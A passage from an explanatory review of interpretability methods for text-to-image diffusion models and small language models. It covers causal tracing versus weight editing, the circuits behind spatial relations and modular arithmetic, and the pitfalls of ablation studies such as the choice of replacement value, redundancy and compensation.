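For two groups, a 90% to 10% split gives a fairness of 0.2, a 70% to 30% split gives 0.6, and an even split gives 1. In tests with 100 occupations on FLUX.1-dev, steering raised fairness from 0.084 to 0.600 for gender and from 0.164 to 0.489 for race, with little loss of image quality. A program guessed gender and race from the faces, so its errors affect these figures.

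Steering the image tokens also changed the text tokens. Early in a Stable Diffusion 3 run, the text activations for a prompt that doesn't mention gender or race come to resemble those of the stereotyped prompt. When Chen and colleagues steered only the image tokens, the text activations moved away from those of the stereotyped prompt. In a model with joint attention, an intervention may therefore affect the picture through the text tokens, even if it doesn't edit them directly.

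### Is the place that tracing finds the best place to edit?

Research on language models gives reason to doubt that a layer that restores Van Gogh's style is the right one to edit to remove it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer shows which layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, and 652 facts such as "Paris is located in France". They traced each fact by corrupting the word "Paris" and measuring how much of the probability of "France" returned when they restored a few adjacent layers. Then they used an editing method called ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers.

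Tracing didn't predict where editing would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate weakens this evidence against tracing. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also tried several other editing tasks, and tracing was related to success in one designed to resemble it, where the edit had to restore the correct answer from a corrupted input. Even there, always editing an early or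 middle layer worked better than choosing layers by their tracing results.

Tracing finds where information about a fact is present during a run, but an edit elsewhere can override that information. Suppose layer 1 retrieves the fact that Paris is in France and layer 2 passes it on. Tracing would identify layer 1, but changing layer 2 so that it outputs "Italy" whenever it receives "Paris" and "France" would work equally well. Hase and colleagues conclude that a successful edit at a traced location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best choice.

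The best evidence that tracing helps find where to edit image models comes from DiffQuickFix. Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to each of the 12 self-attention layers in the text encoder. It worked at the first layer, which tracing had identified, and failed at the other 11. ROME, by contrast, worked almost anywhere in GPT-J. But the image result is averaged over styles, objects and facts, so it can't show whether concepts with stronger tracing effects are easier to edit.

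The text encoder's first self-attention layer also isn't the only place where an edit works. LocoEdit removes the same styles from the same model by changing cross-attention layers in the U-Net, and does slightly less damage to images generated from unrelated prompts. Tracing had mostly ruled out this type of layer, even though editing it works at least as well for style as editing the layer that tracing identified in the text encoder.

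Chen and colleagues provide a direct comparison between selected and unselected layers. On Stable Diffusion 3, they also steered randomly chosen layers:

| Layers steered | Fairness: gender | Fairness: race | Fairness: gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Hubs | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Steering the hubs worked best in all three cases, so the tracing was informative. But steering random layers achieved between 65% and 72% of the hubs' improvement, so other layers can also influence gender and race. Image quality was almost the same with hubs and random layers for gender or race alone. For the combination, it was clearly lower with hubs (0.670 compared with 0.743), so part of their advantage there may come from a stronger intervention.

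Zarei and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the blocks they located preserves unrelated content better than fine-tuning all the blocks. In 2024, Basu and colleagues similarly showed examples in which editing every cross-attention layer produced wrong images but editing only the selected layers didn't. However, changing fewer weights may do less damage wherever they are, so editing an equal number of other layers is a better control than editing the whole model.

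LocoGen probably predicts good places to edit because it resembles the edit that follows. It gives some layers the keys and values of a neutral prompt, and LocoEdit then changes those layers' weights so that they permanently produce nearly the same keys and values. Causal tracing restores content in a damaged run, which is quite different from removing content from a healthy one. Hase and colleagues likewise found that tracing results were related to editing success when the editing task resembled tracing. The DeepFloyd result shows that the resemblance has to be close. In that case, the trial changed the whole prompt while the edit changed only one word, and the edit failed.

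## Can interventions show how a model arranges a picture, and not only where content is controlled?

When a prompt names Van Gogh, giving a few layers of Stable Diffusion a neutral prompt instead removes his style, so those layers control it. But this doesn't show how they turn his name into brushstrokes. To explain a computation, we have to know the order of its steps and what each step passes to the next, and then make a prediction that an intervention could prove wrong. Researchers use the term "circuit" for components that carry out a task together and the connections between them.

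Spatial relations are a good subject for such a study because "a square above a circle" and "a circle above a square" contain the same words but describe different pictures. Text-to-image models often get these prompts wrong. Wang, Fan and Pan trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on prompts of this kind and looked for the circuit that produces the correct arrangement (*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026).

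### Two shapes on a grey background

The training set has 10,000 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Each shows two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, with a caption such as "red triangle is above blue circle". The tests use eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals. Each relation has several phrasings, and the captions omit colour words at random.

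The largest model has 12 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each and generates an image in 14 denoising steps on an 8 by 8 grid of image tokens. The prompt enters only through cross-attention, so everything the model uses from the prompt passes through these 144 heads.

Wang and colleagues compared three text encoders. With T5, which DeepFloyd also uses, each word's vector reflects the whole sentence. The random encoder gives each word a fixed random vector, regardless of its neighbours, and adds a signal for its position in the prompt. The third encoder omits the position signal, so the model receives the words in no order. With this encoder, the model drew the right shapes in 86% of pictures, the right shapes and colours in 42%, and the right shapes and colours in the right arrangement in 21%. One would expect the score to halve twice, because without word order the model would have to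 pick at random which colour belongs to which shape, and then which object comes first.

### Choosing heads before intervening

Wang and colleagues used two methods to decide which heads to test. The first summarises attention maps. They generated 49 pictures for each of 96 prompts and used an image-processing program to find the image tokens where each shape appeared. For each head, they summed the attention from those tokens to one category of words, such as the relation words, and averaged it over the denoising steps.

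In the model with random word vectors, head 8 of layer 2, which we can call the relation head, dominated the attention from the first object to the relation words. For the second object, several heads attended to the relation words. Head 3 of layer 4, the shape head, connected each object to its own shape word.

The second method needs only the weights and no pictures. It multiplies each head's queries by its keys directly:

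score = (p W_Q) · (r W_K),

where p is the vector that encodes a position in the picture, r is the vector for a relation word, and W_Q and W_K are the head's learned matrices. Doing this for all 64 positions gives a map for each relation. For "above", the ideal map is highest at the top and falls evenly towards the bottom. The researchers subtract the mean from both maps and compute their cosine similarity.

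For example, suppose a single column has three positions and the ideal pattern is (1, 0, −1). If a head's scores are (5, 3, 1), subtracting the mean gives (2, 0, −2), and the similarity to the ideal pattern is 1. If the scores are (5, 1, 3), subtracting the mean gives (2, −2, 0), and the similarity is 0.5. The method assumes that position dominates the query, which is most plausible early in denoising, when there is little else in the picture.

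Both methods only suggest candidates, and attention is a poor guide to importance in some larger models. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-Image, whose text encoder wraps every prompt in the fixed markers of a chat format. On short prompts, 76% of the attention from image to text went to five of these markers. In the late denoising steps, removing the quarter of all heads that attended most to the prompt's own words lowered the score on GenEval, a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts, by only 1.4 points. However, this test would miss a head that matters only in the early steps.

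In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) suppressed the token that received the most attention at each step in Stable Diffusion 3. Over 553 prompts, the pictures matched their descriptions as well as before, but they changed about six times as much as when random tokens were suppressed.

### A tag, then a shape

For the model with random word vectors, Wang and colleagues propose a circuit with two stages:

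1. The relation head compares each position in the picture with the relation word. For "above", positions near the top attend to the word most. They therefore receive more of the head's output, which acts as a tag for the place where the first object belongs.
2. Two layers later, the tag affects the queries of the shape head. Tagged positions attend to the first shape word, for example "square", and receive the information needed to draw it.

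The timing fits this order. The relation head is active from the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise. The shape head is most active between steps 4 and 8, at about the same time as the objects become visible at their final positions. The relation head's map for "below and to the right" is close to the sum of its maps for "below" and "right", so the model can build a diagonal from two simpler directions.

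### What ablation confirms

If this account is right, ablating the relation head should disturb the arrangement, and ablating the shape head should disturb the shapes. When Wang and colleagues removed the relation head's attention to relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. When they removed the shape head's attention to shape words, shape accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect.

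The baseline of 67% is puzzling because Wang and colleagues describe their models as nearly perfect. In their full evaluation, this model's relation accuracy was 82% to 86%, depending on the prompt's wording. Even these figures understate how well it handles relations, because a picture counts as wrong if either object is missing or has the wrong colour. With the wording used in training, 85.5% of pictures had both objects right, and 84.3% also had the right arrangement. So when the model drew the correct objects, it arranged them correctly about 99% of the time.

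These figures come from a loose score, which accepts an object to the upper right as "above". A strict score, which requires exactly the stated relation, gives 61% to 76%. The baseline of 67% would fit the strict score, but the paper states that its main text uses the loose one. The baseline can't come from a smaller model, since only the largest has a head numbered 8. The ablation may have used different prompts or a different checkpoint, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

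The remaining 33% means different things under the two scores. With eight equally common relations, a random arrangement counts as correct one time in eight under the strict score. Under the loose score, it counts as correct roughly 30% of the time, if positions vary as they do in the training pictures. Ablating one head out of 144 would therefore have erased almost all of the model's ability to handle relations under the loose score, but left more than a third of its advantage over chance under the strict score.

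The model still succeeded in 76% of pictures, while guessing two different shapes out of three would succeed a third of the time. Heads other than the shape head must therefore supply shape information too, and they may compensate for one another, as redundant tree channels can.

*A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, by Li and Wang, reports this kind of compensation in a six-layer model with a T5 encoder. Zeroing one head lowered spatial accuracy from 84% to 35%. Zeroing a second head as well lowered it to about 20%, although zeroing the second head alone lowered it by only about 7 percentage points. A later stage, spread over layer 2, attaches colours and shapes to the objects. Ablating this stage alone had almost no effect, but ablating it together with layer 0 damaged colours and shapes far more than the separate effects would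 suggest. A study that ablated one part at a time, or measured only spatial accuracy, would have missed this stage's role.

### Injecting the tag

Ablation shows that both heads matter, but it doesn't show that the shape head uses the relation head's output, since the two could work independently. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the shape head an artificial input made of the position vectors plus the relation head's output. The tagged positions then attended to "square". This attention was weak without the relation head's output.

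This is the best evidence that the two heads form a circuit, because it shows that the first head's output is enough to direct the second. But the artificial input omits the other contents of the image tokens and any changes the layers in between would have made to the tag, so it never occurs in ordinary use. The test also measures attention, not the finished picture. A stronger test would write the tag at a different place during a normal run. If the model relies on the tag, the square should appear there, even when the prompt specifies another position. Wang and colleagues report no such test for this model.

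They did find similar relation heads in two smaller models with random word vectors. The smallest model had none, and its strict relation accuracy was 5%. But it drew both objects correctly in only about 20% of pictures, so it may have been too small for the whole task.

### The same task by another route

With T5 as the text encoder, the model scored 81% on the training wording, close to the 84% it scored with random word vectors. To see which words it used, Wang and colleagues blocked the image's attention to one word at a time. Blocking the relation word made little difference. Blocking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and blocking the second lowered the scores for shapes, colours and relations by 50%. T5 has already mixed the relation into the vector for the second shape word, so the model can get both the object and the relation from that one token.

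To confirm this, the researchers estimated which part of that vector represents each relation. They then took a prompt with "lower left", subtracted the vector for that relation and added three times the vector for "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. The relation vector can therefore control the arrangement, although tripling it may go beyond what ordinary prompts produce.

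The researchers' first search missed this route. Wang (2025), in *Poster at NEMI 2025 Workshop on Circuit underlying relational object generation*, reported that no relation head emerged with T5. The search missed the head because it used attention maps that linked objects to relation words, which the T5 model barely uses. When the researchers later applied the weight-based method to the relation part of the second shape word, they found a head in layer 3 that turns it into the expected spatial pattern.

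The two models respond very differently to small changes in the prompt. The table gives loose relation accuracy for the largest models, including one with a CLIP text encoder:

| Wording | Random word vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| "the" before the second object | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| "is" left out | 82% | 61% | 76% |

With "the" added, the T5 model drew both objects correctly slightly more often than before, but put them in the wrong places. Averaged over all eight relations, the first object was 34 pixels to the left of the second, when the average offset should have been close to zero. The extra word changes T5's vector for the shape word that follows, and part of that change lies along the directions that represent relations. With random word vectors, adding "the" leaves the other words' vectors unchanged and only moves some of them one position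 later.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reading everything from one token makes a model fragile, but their own CLIP results suggest that fragility also depends on how much adding a harmless word changes the text encoder's vector for that token. In a smaller CLIP model, blocking the relation word also made little difference, blocking the second shape word did the most damage, and ablating two relation heads brought spatial accuracy down towards chance. Yet adding "the" did little harm to CLIP models' performance.

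Models with the same output can have different mechanisms, like the two generators of eyes that made identical images but behaved differently when stretched. The T5 model and the model with random word vectors look nearly equivalent when tested only on the training wording, but strengthening attention to the relation word, as some proposed fixes for spatial errors might, could help one and do almost nothing for the other.

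### Arithmetic with letters

A diffusion model's circuit can also carry out a calculation with a known formula. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), the letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives pictures of two letters and has to draw the letter for their sum, subtracting 23 if the sum is above 22. For example, U and F stand for 20 and 5, which add up to 25, so the correct answer is C, which stands for 2.

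One way to do this is to treat the numbers as angles on a circle, because adding angles also starts again after a full turn. The calculation then needs the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb),

where w sets how fast the angle grows with the number. If the model works this way, it should first represent a and b separately as sines and cosines and then multiply them. In a version with one picture per letter, Kim and colleagues found the separate terms in the attention layer and the products at the input to the next layer. The formula explained between 87% and 96% of the variance in the quantities they tested. This is a much more exact account than "this layer affects the answer", but the evidence is a match between activations and a formula, not an intervention on the product terms.

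Kim and colleagues intervened on the picture in a version with 256 handwritten examples of each letter. Partway through denoising, they replaced the unfinished answer with a wrong letter at the same noise level. The model could correct the letter in the early steps, but it never did from step 20 of 50 onward. By then the visible letter evidently affects the output more than the two inputs do, though the model might still be doing the arithmetic without using the result. Kim and colleagues argue that the arithmetic has stopped, because the circular pattern in the activations breaks up at about the same step. They leave open whether models use similar mechanisms for other tasks.

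### From small models to large ones

Wang and colleagues tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained text-to-image model. It handles spatial relations so poorly that only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word and some was in the nouns. This differs from the small T5 model, which hardly depended on the relation word, even though PixArt-Sigma also uses a T5 encoder. Weight-based screening identified three candidate heads, but the researchers don't report ablating them. The pretrained model may therefore have a similar circuit, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

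Newer architectures may route the prompt differently. In the small models, the text vectors stay the same throughout the transformer, so the image tokens can't write anything into the text. In Qwen-Image, text and image tokens update each other in every layer, which allows an indirect route that Li and colleagues describe. The image tokens take up the prompt's content in the first layer, and the chat markers pick up the object's identity from the image tokens in the second. Deeper layers then get the identity from the markers. At the start, the markers contain almost nothing specific to the prompt, and replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the picture nearly unchanged.

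Some studies use the word "circuit" for less than this. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) distinguishes eight kinds of attention, with roles such as edge detection and texture analysis, and reports that ablations worsened performance by 25.6% to 128.3%. These losses show that the ablated parts matter, but not that a part labelled "edge detection" detects edges, since ablating a part with a different function could do as much damage.

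The most detailed attempt on a large pretrained model is Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, which traces connections between features in FLUX.1-schnell. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so they describe what the layer does and not only what it contains. The researchers replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders and keep the attention weights fixed at their values for one prompt. The input to a chosen feature then becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features:

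contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection.

An earlier feature with activation 2, multiplied by a connection strength of 0.3, contributes 0.6 to the target feature. Repeating the calculation for the main contributors gives a graph of what produces the target feature. Mazur and colleagues use the graph to form a hypothesis, then strengthen or weaken some of its features while the model generates a picture. In ten experiments, people labelled the pictures without knowing which ones came from an intervention. Changing features chosen from the graph was better at overriding an object's usual colour than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together.

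Each graph explains one feature at one denoising step, and the graphs cover only 16 of the model's 57 blocks. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so their cases don't show how much of the model's behaviour such graphs can explain. The graphs also hold attention weights fixed, which limits their use for questions of layout. In the two-stage circuit of Wang and colleagues, the tag works by changing where the shape head attends. A graph with fixed attention weights could show "square" reaching the upper part of the picture, but not how "above" directs it there.

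## What follows from an effect, and what from finding none?

We can measure the effect of ablating a channel accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the channel does. The size of the effect depends on the value that replaces the original activation, so ablation may remove the windows from a picture of a kitchen even if the channel doesn't normally help produce them. The windows may also stay when the channel does help produce them, because another channel has the same function.

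### Necessary, sufficient or both

A component is necessary for generating a window if the window disappears without it, and sufficient if activating it makes a window appear where there was none. Ablation tests necessity, while insertion tests sufficiency, as does causal tracing, which restores one activation in a corrupted run.

Suppose channels A and B can each be on or off. In one generator, the later layers draw a window if at least one channel is on. In another, they draw it only if both channels are on.

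| Intervention | Generator that needs A or B | Generator that needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both on, ablate A | Window stays | Window disappears |
| Both on, ablate both | Window disappears | Window disappears |
| Both off, force A on | Window appears | No window |
| Both off, force both on | Window appears | Window appears |

If one generator draws a window when either of two channels is active, ablating one channel at a time has no effect. If a second generator draws a window only when both are active, forcing on one channel at a time has no effect. A researcher who runs both tests will find both channels in either generator. But both tests miss the channels when a window needs any two of three. Ablating one leaves the other two active, and forcing on one isn't enough, so the researcher has to intervene on pairs to see that the channels matter.

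Bau and colleagues ran both tests in 2020 on an image classifier, VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For the class "ski resort", they set each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer to zero and ranked the channels by the loss of accuracy. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Then they removed channels in groups:

| Channels removed | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
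|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The classifier could hardly tell ski resorts from other scenes without the 20 channels, so they are necessary as a group. Its accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points when it kept just those 20, so they are also nearly sufficient, given the intact earlier layers. Results for the other classes were similar. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%, and removing the other 492 reduced it by 3.6 points.

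### Effects that disappear in an average

Removing the 20 ski-resort channels lowered accuracy over all scenes by only 0.7 points, but this small drop doesn't show that the channels are unimportant. Ski resorts make up one in 365 test images, so even a classifier that failed on all of them would lose at most 0.27 points overall. The actual loss was larger, so the channels must also matter for some other scenes, which is plausible for detectors of snow and trees.

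An average effect can also hide what a channel in a generator does. Suppose one channel draws domes, which appear in 2 of every 100 pictures and cover 5,000 pixels each. Ablating it removes an average of 100 building pixels per picture. Ablating another channel removes 100 building pixels from every picture. The averages are equal, but only the first channel has a specific role. Averaging separately over pictures with and without domes would reveal the difference.

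### What replaces the original value?

Suppose a channel has the value 6 in one image and an average of 5 over all images, and the output is twice its value. Three common replacements give three different effects:

| Replacement | Output falls by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12 | How much does the output depend on the channel's whole signal? |
| The average, 5 | 2 | How much does it depend on what is unusual about this image? |
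| 4, from another image | 4 | How would it change if this channel behaved as it did in that image? |

These figures are all correct, but they aren't comparable. Ten of the 12 points lost when the channel is set to zero come from a contribution the channel also makes in an average image.

This shared contribution can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to choose between two capital cities, and selected 12 neurons with a large effect on its answers. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by which the right answer's score exceeded the wrong one's by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

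Yet replacing the 12 values with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The values typically differed from their averages by only 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal relates to a particular capital. The random control couldn't reveal this, because it only shows that the chosen neurons matter more than others.

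This objection applies less to Bau and colleagues' tree channels, which they chose because the activation maps were high at trees and lower elsewhere. A nearly constant channel can't show that pattern. Researchers who choose channels only by the damage that zeroing them causes need a swap as a second test.

#### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component with whichever constant does the least damage on average. Only the damage from deleting information that later layers need reflects the component's importance. The rest comes from what they call "spoofing", which gives those layers false or contradictory information.

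Suppose a channel is −1 in half of all images and +1 in the rest, and the later layers use only its square. The output is always 1, so it doesn't depend on which of the two values the channel has. But replacing the channel with its average, 0, which is off-support because the channel never takes that value by itself, lowers the output to 0 and makes the channel look essential. Replacing it with the constant 1 leaves every output unchanged, which correctly shows that the difference between the two values doesn't matter.

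Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than the best constant, which they search for with gradient descent. They tested this constant on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average, and 17.7% as much as values taken from random other sentences. By their definition, the extra damage from each of the other replacements was spoofing.

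They also used the method to trace facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Applying it to an image generator would require choosing a measure of distance between images to minimise, and the best constant would depend on that measure.

#### Noise or a different name

Causal tracing also depends on a replacement, because the researcher has to corrupt the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of doing this. One adds random noise to the important words, as Basu and colleagues did with "Van Gogh". The other replaces them with similar words, for example replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum".

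In GPT-2 XL, restoring middle layers produced a peak two to five times as high after adding noise as after replacing the words. In GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different attention heads as important for the sentences about Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network as well as removing information. Heads that copy a name normally give the correct name 58% of their attention, but after noise was added, they gave the two names 26% and 21%.

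"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends corrupting a prompt by replacing words, where possible, rather than by adding noise. Its tests covered only language models, including GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the recommendation may not hold for image generators. One could test it on Stable Diffusion by repeating the tracing of Van Gogh's style, but replacing "Van Gogh" with "Monet" in the prompt instead of adding noise.

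Zhang and Nanda also found that a measure can miss an effect when its value is already near the minimum. In one corrupted run, the probability of the correct name was only 0.03, so a head that lowers this probability could have almost no measurable effect. One such head went undetected. Similarly, if a corrupted picture contains no trees, counting tree pixels can't detect a channel that suppresses trees.

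### When another component does the same job

Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has several causes and each would have been enough. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, the bottle still breaks when one rock is taken away, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interventions on single components systematically miss causes of this kind.

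When the effects of two channels partly overlap, ablating them one at a time underestimates their joint effect. Suppose channels A and B each add 3 to a later channel that can't exceed 4. With both on, its value is 4. Ablating either lowers it by 1, but ablating both lowers it by 4, twice the sum of the single effects. If both start off, forcing either on adds 3, but forcing both on adds only 4 instead of 6. So redundancy makes the effect of ablating both channels larger than the sum of the single effects, and the effect of forcing both on smaller.

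In language models, the joint effect of several interventions can be smaller or larger than the sum of their single effects. Yavuz gave three small models questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone could make a model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, the joint effects were about 80% of the sum of the single effects. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several adjacent layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the peaks from restoring them one at a time.

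The second result suggests that layers may have a combined effect that no single layer has. However, restoring several layers also keeps corrupted information out of all of them, which may account for some of the difference. Combined effects may also explain why tracing single layers of DeepFloyd's U-Net found no strong effect.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components often add up. Yavuz's later results come close to demonstrating it. In 17 of the 28 cases where intervening on the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it, judging by the scores rather than the generated text. This shows that there are several ways to change the answer, but it doesn't show that several components independently produced the original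 one.

#### Compensation after an ablation

With compensation, the second component takes over only after the first has failed. Suppose channel A has the value 4 and a later channel, B, has the value 3 − A, or zero if that is negative. The output is A + B.

| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ablate B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate A, hold B at its ordinary value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

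Suppose component A supplies all 4 units of an output in the ordinary run, but ablating A lowers the output by only 1. Component B, which seems to do nothing while A is intact, supplies the other 3 once A is gone. Ablating A while holding B at its ordinary value measures what A contributes without this compensation. Recording B before and after A is ablated distinguishes compensation from overdetermination, because an overdetermining B would already be active before the ablation.

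Mueller cites two examples in language models. Backup heads take over when the usual attention heads are ablated, and in the Hydra effect, later layers make up for the loss of an earlier one. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review work on attention heads and conclude that a head's importance can depend on which other heads are present, so a single removal doesn't measure a fixed property of the head.

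In Li and Wang's small diffusion transformer for spatial relations, ablating the second most important head does more damage when the first has already been ablated. This is some evidence that one head in an image generator can make up for the loss of another. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether ablating the first head changed the second head's output or whether the second was already doing the same work.

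### A chain of effects may not reach the picture

Even if one channel affects a second, and the second affects the picture, the first may not affect the picture. Mueller gives the example of a boulder rolling towards a hiker. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would have survived without it.

The same pattern can occur in a network. Suppose a later channel B copies A, and the output is 5 + B − A. When A is 3, B is also 3 and the output is 5. Ablating A also makes B zero and leaves the output at 5, while ablating only B lowers it to 2. So A affects B and B affects the output, but A has no overall effect on the output.

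A graph of connections, such as those Mazur and colleagues built for FLUX.1-schnell, can't establish that a feature at one end affects the picture. Multiplying the strengths along a single path isn't enough either, because another path may cancel its effect.

Excluding every component that has no effect on the output would cause a different problem, since A is needed to explain where B's value comes from. Mueller describes a circuit in Pythia 70M, a small language model, in which a feature for continuing numbered lists had nothing leading to it, because the search had kept only features that affected the model's final answer. When Mueller measured effects on the list feature, earlier features for numbers and sequences appeared. Researchers should report effects on the next component separately from effects on the final output, because a component can have the first without the second.

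### Several explanations for the same network

Even if researchers could test every combination of components, more than one explanation might fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logic problems to see how often this happens. One of these problems is XOR, for which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Two ways to compute it are

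(a or b) and not (a and b),
(a and not b) or (b and not a).

The methods give the same results for all four combinations of inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. Intervening on those steps might show which method a network uses.

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, the neurons in each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's steps. They found 159 mappings between steps and neurons for which every swap in the network had exactly the predicted result, including at least one for each algorithm.

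The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it makes correct predictions or lets us control the network. This is reasonable for editing. DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit can both remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, even though they change different layers. But to show that the model stores his style in one particular layer, we have to rule out the alternatives.

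Another reply is that these networks are tiny and their tasks artificial. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, therefore looked for circuits in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The study varied the discovery method, type of ablation, measure of success and other settings, all taken from published implementations. Of the combinations tested, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. When Mahale turned each circuit into a standard description, 47.9% of the descriptions placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6% mainly in late layers.

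Mahale found almost no functional agreement beyond chance between circuits that look different (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that they don't perform the same computation. Little of the disagreement between descriptions seems to come from mixing types of ablation, which test different things and so needn't give matching results. Using a single type of ablation lowered the share of pairs with different descriptions only from 73.2% to 70.1%, and using a single measure of success lowered it to 59.4%.

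However, the circuits were not arbitrary, since 27.5% of pairs of same-size circuits had different descriptions, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

An image generator outputs far more numbers than an XOR network, which outputs only one, so an explanation of the whole picture has more to account for. But if researchers measure only the area covered by trees, they have one number per picture, and many explanations may fit it. Measuring the trees' colour and position as well would probably rule out some of these explanations.

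### Which controls help?

A random control should contain as many components as the chosen group, from the same layers and with similar typical activations. Otherwise, intervening on the chosen group may do more damage just because it is more active. Several random draws are better than one, since a single draw may include an important channel by chance.

The chosen components also need testing on new images. Suppose none of the 512 channels in a layer has any effect, but measurement noise makes some appear to. The 20 channels with the highest measured effects will then average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, only because they were selected for being highest. On new images, their average should be about zero. Bau and colleagues avoided this error in the ski-resort experiment by ranking the channels on training images and measuring the losses on others.

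Using several replacement values distinguishes an activation's general contribution from the information it carries about a particular image. When the values are swapped in from another input, it also helps to try an input that lacks the relevant content. In Yavuz's two-step questions, values from an unrelated question typically lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect was a disruption of the original answer. Similarly, a test of whether a group of channels transfers a door should include a swap from a picture without a door. If the old wall disappears in both cases, only the appearance of the door is evidence of a specific transfer.

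Experiments should both ablate a component where the content is present and activate it where the content is absent. In causal tracing, this means restoring clean activations in a corrupted run and putting corrupted activations into a clean one. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration. Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if it has an effect under either intervention, which catches more causes. But an effect found only by activating the component is weaker evidence about ordinary pictures, since the high activation values may trigger the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe.

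Researchers should test pairs as well as single components. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and testing each on 1,000 images would take about 131 million altered runs. Restricting the test to 20 candidates leaves 190 pairs. Choosing candidates by the effect of ablating each one alone would exclude the redundant channels that the test is meant to find, so some should be chosen by a measure that doesn't depend on ablation, such as how well a channel's activation map matches an object. Two channels that each draw the same window would both match it well, even if ablating either one alone changes nothing.
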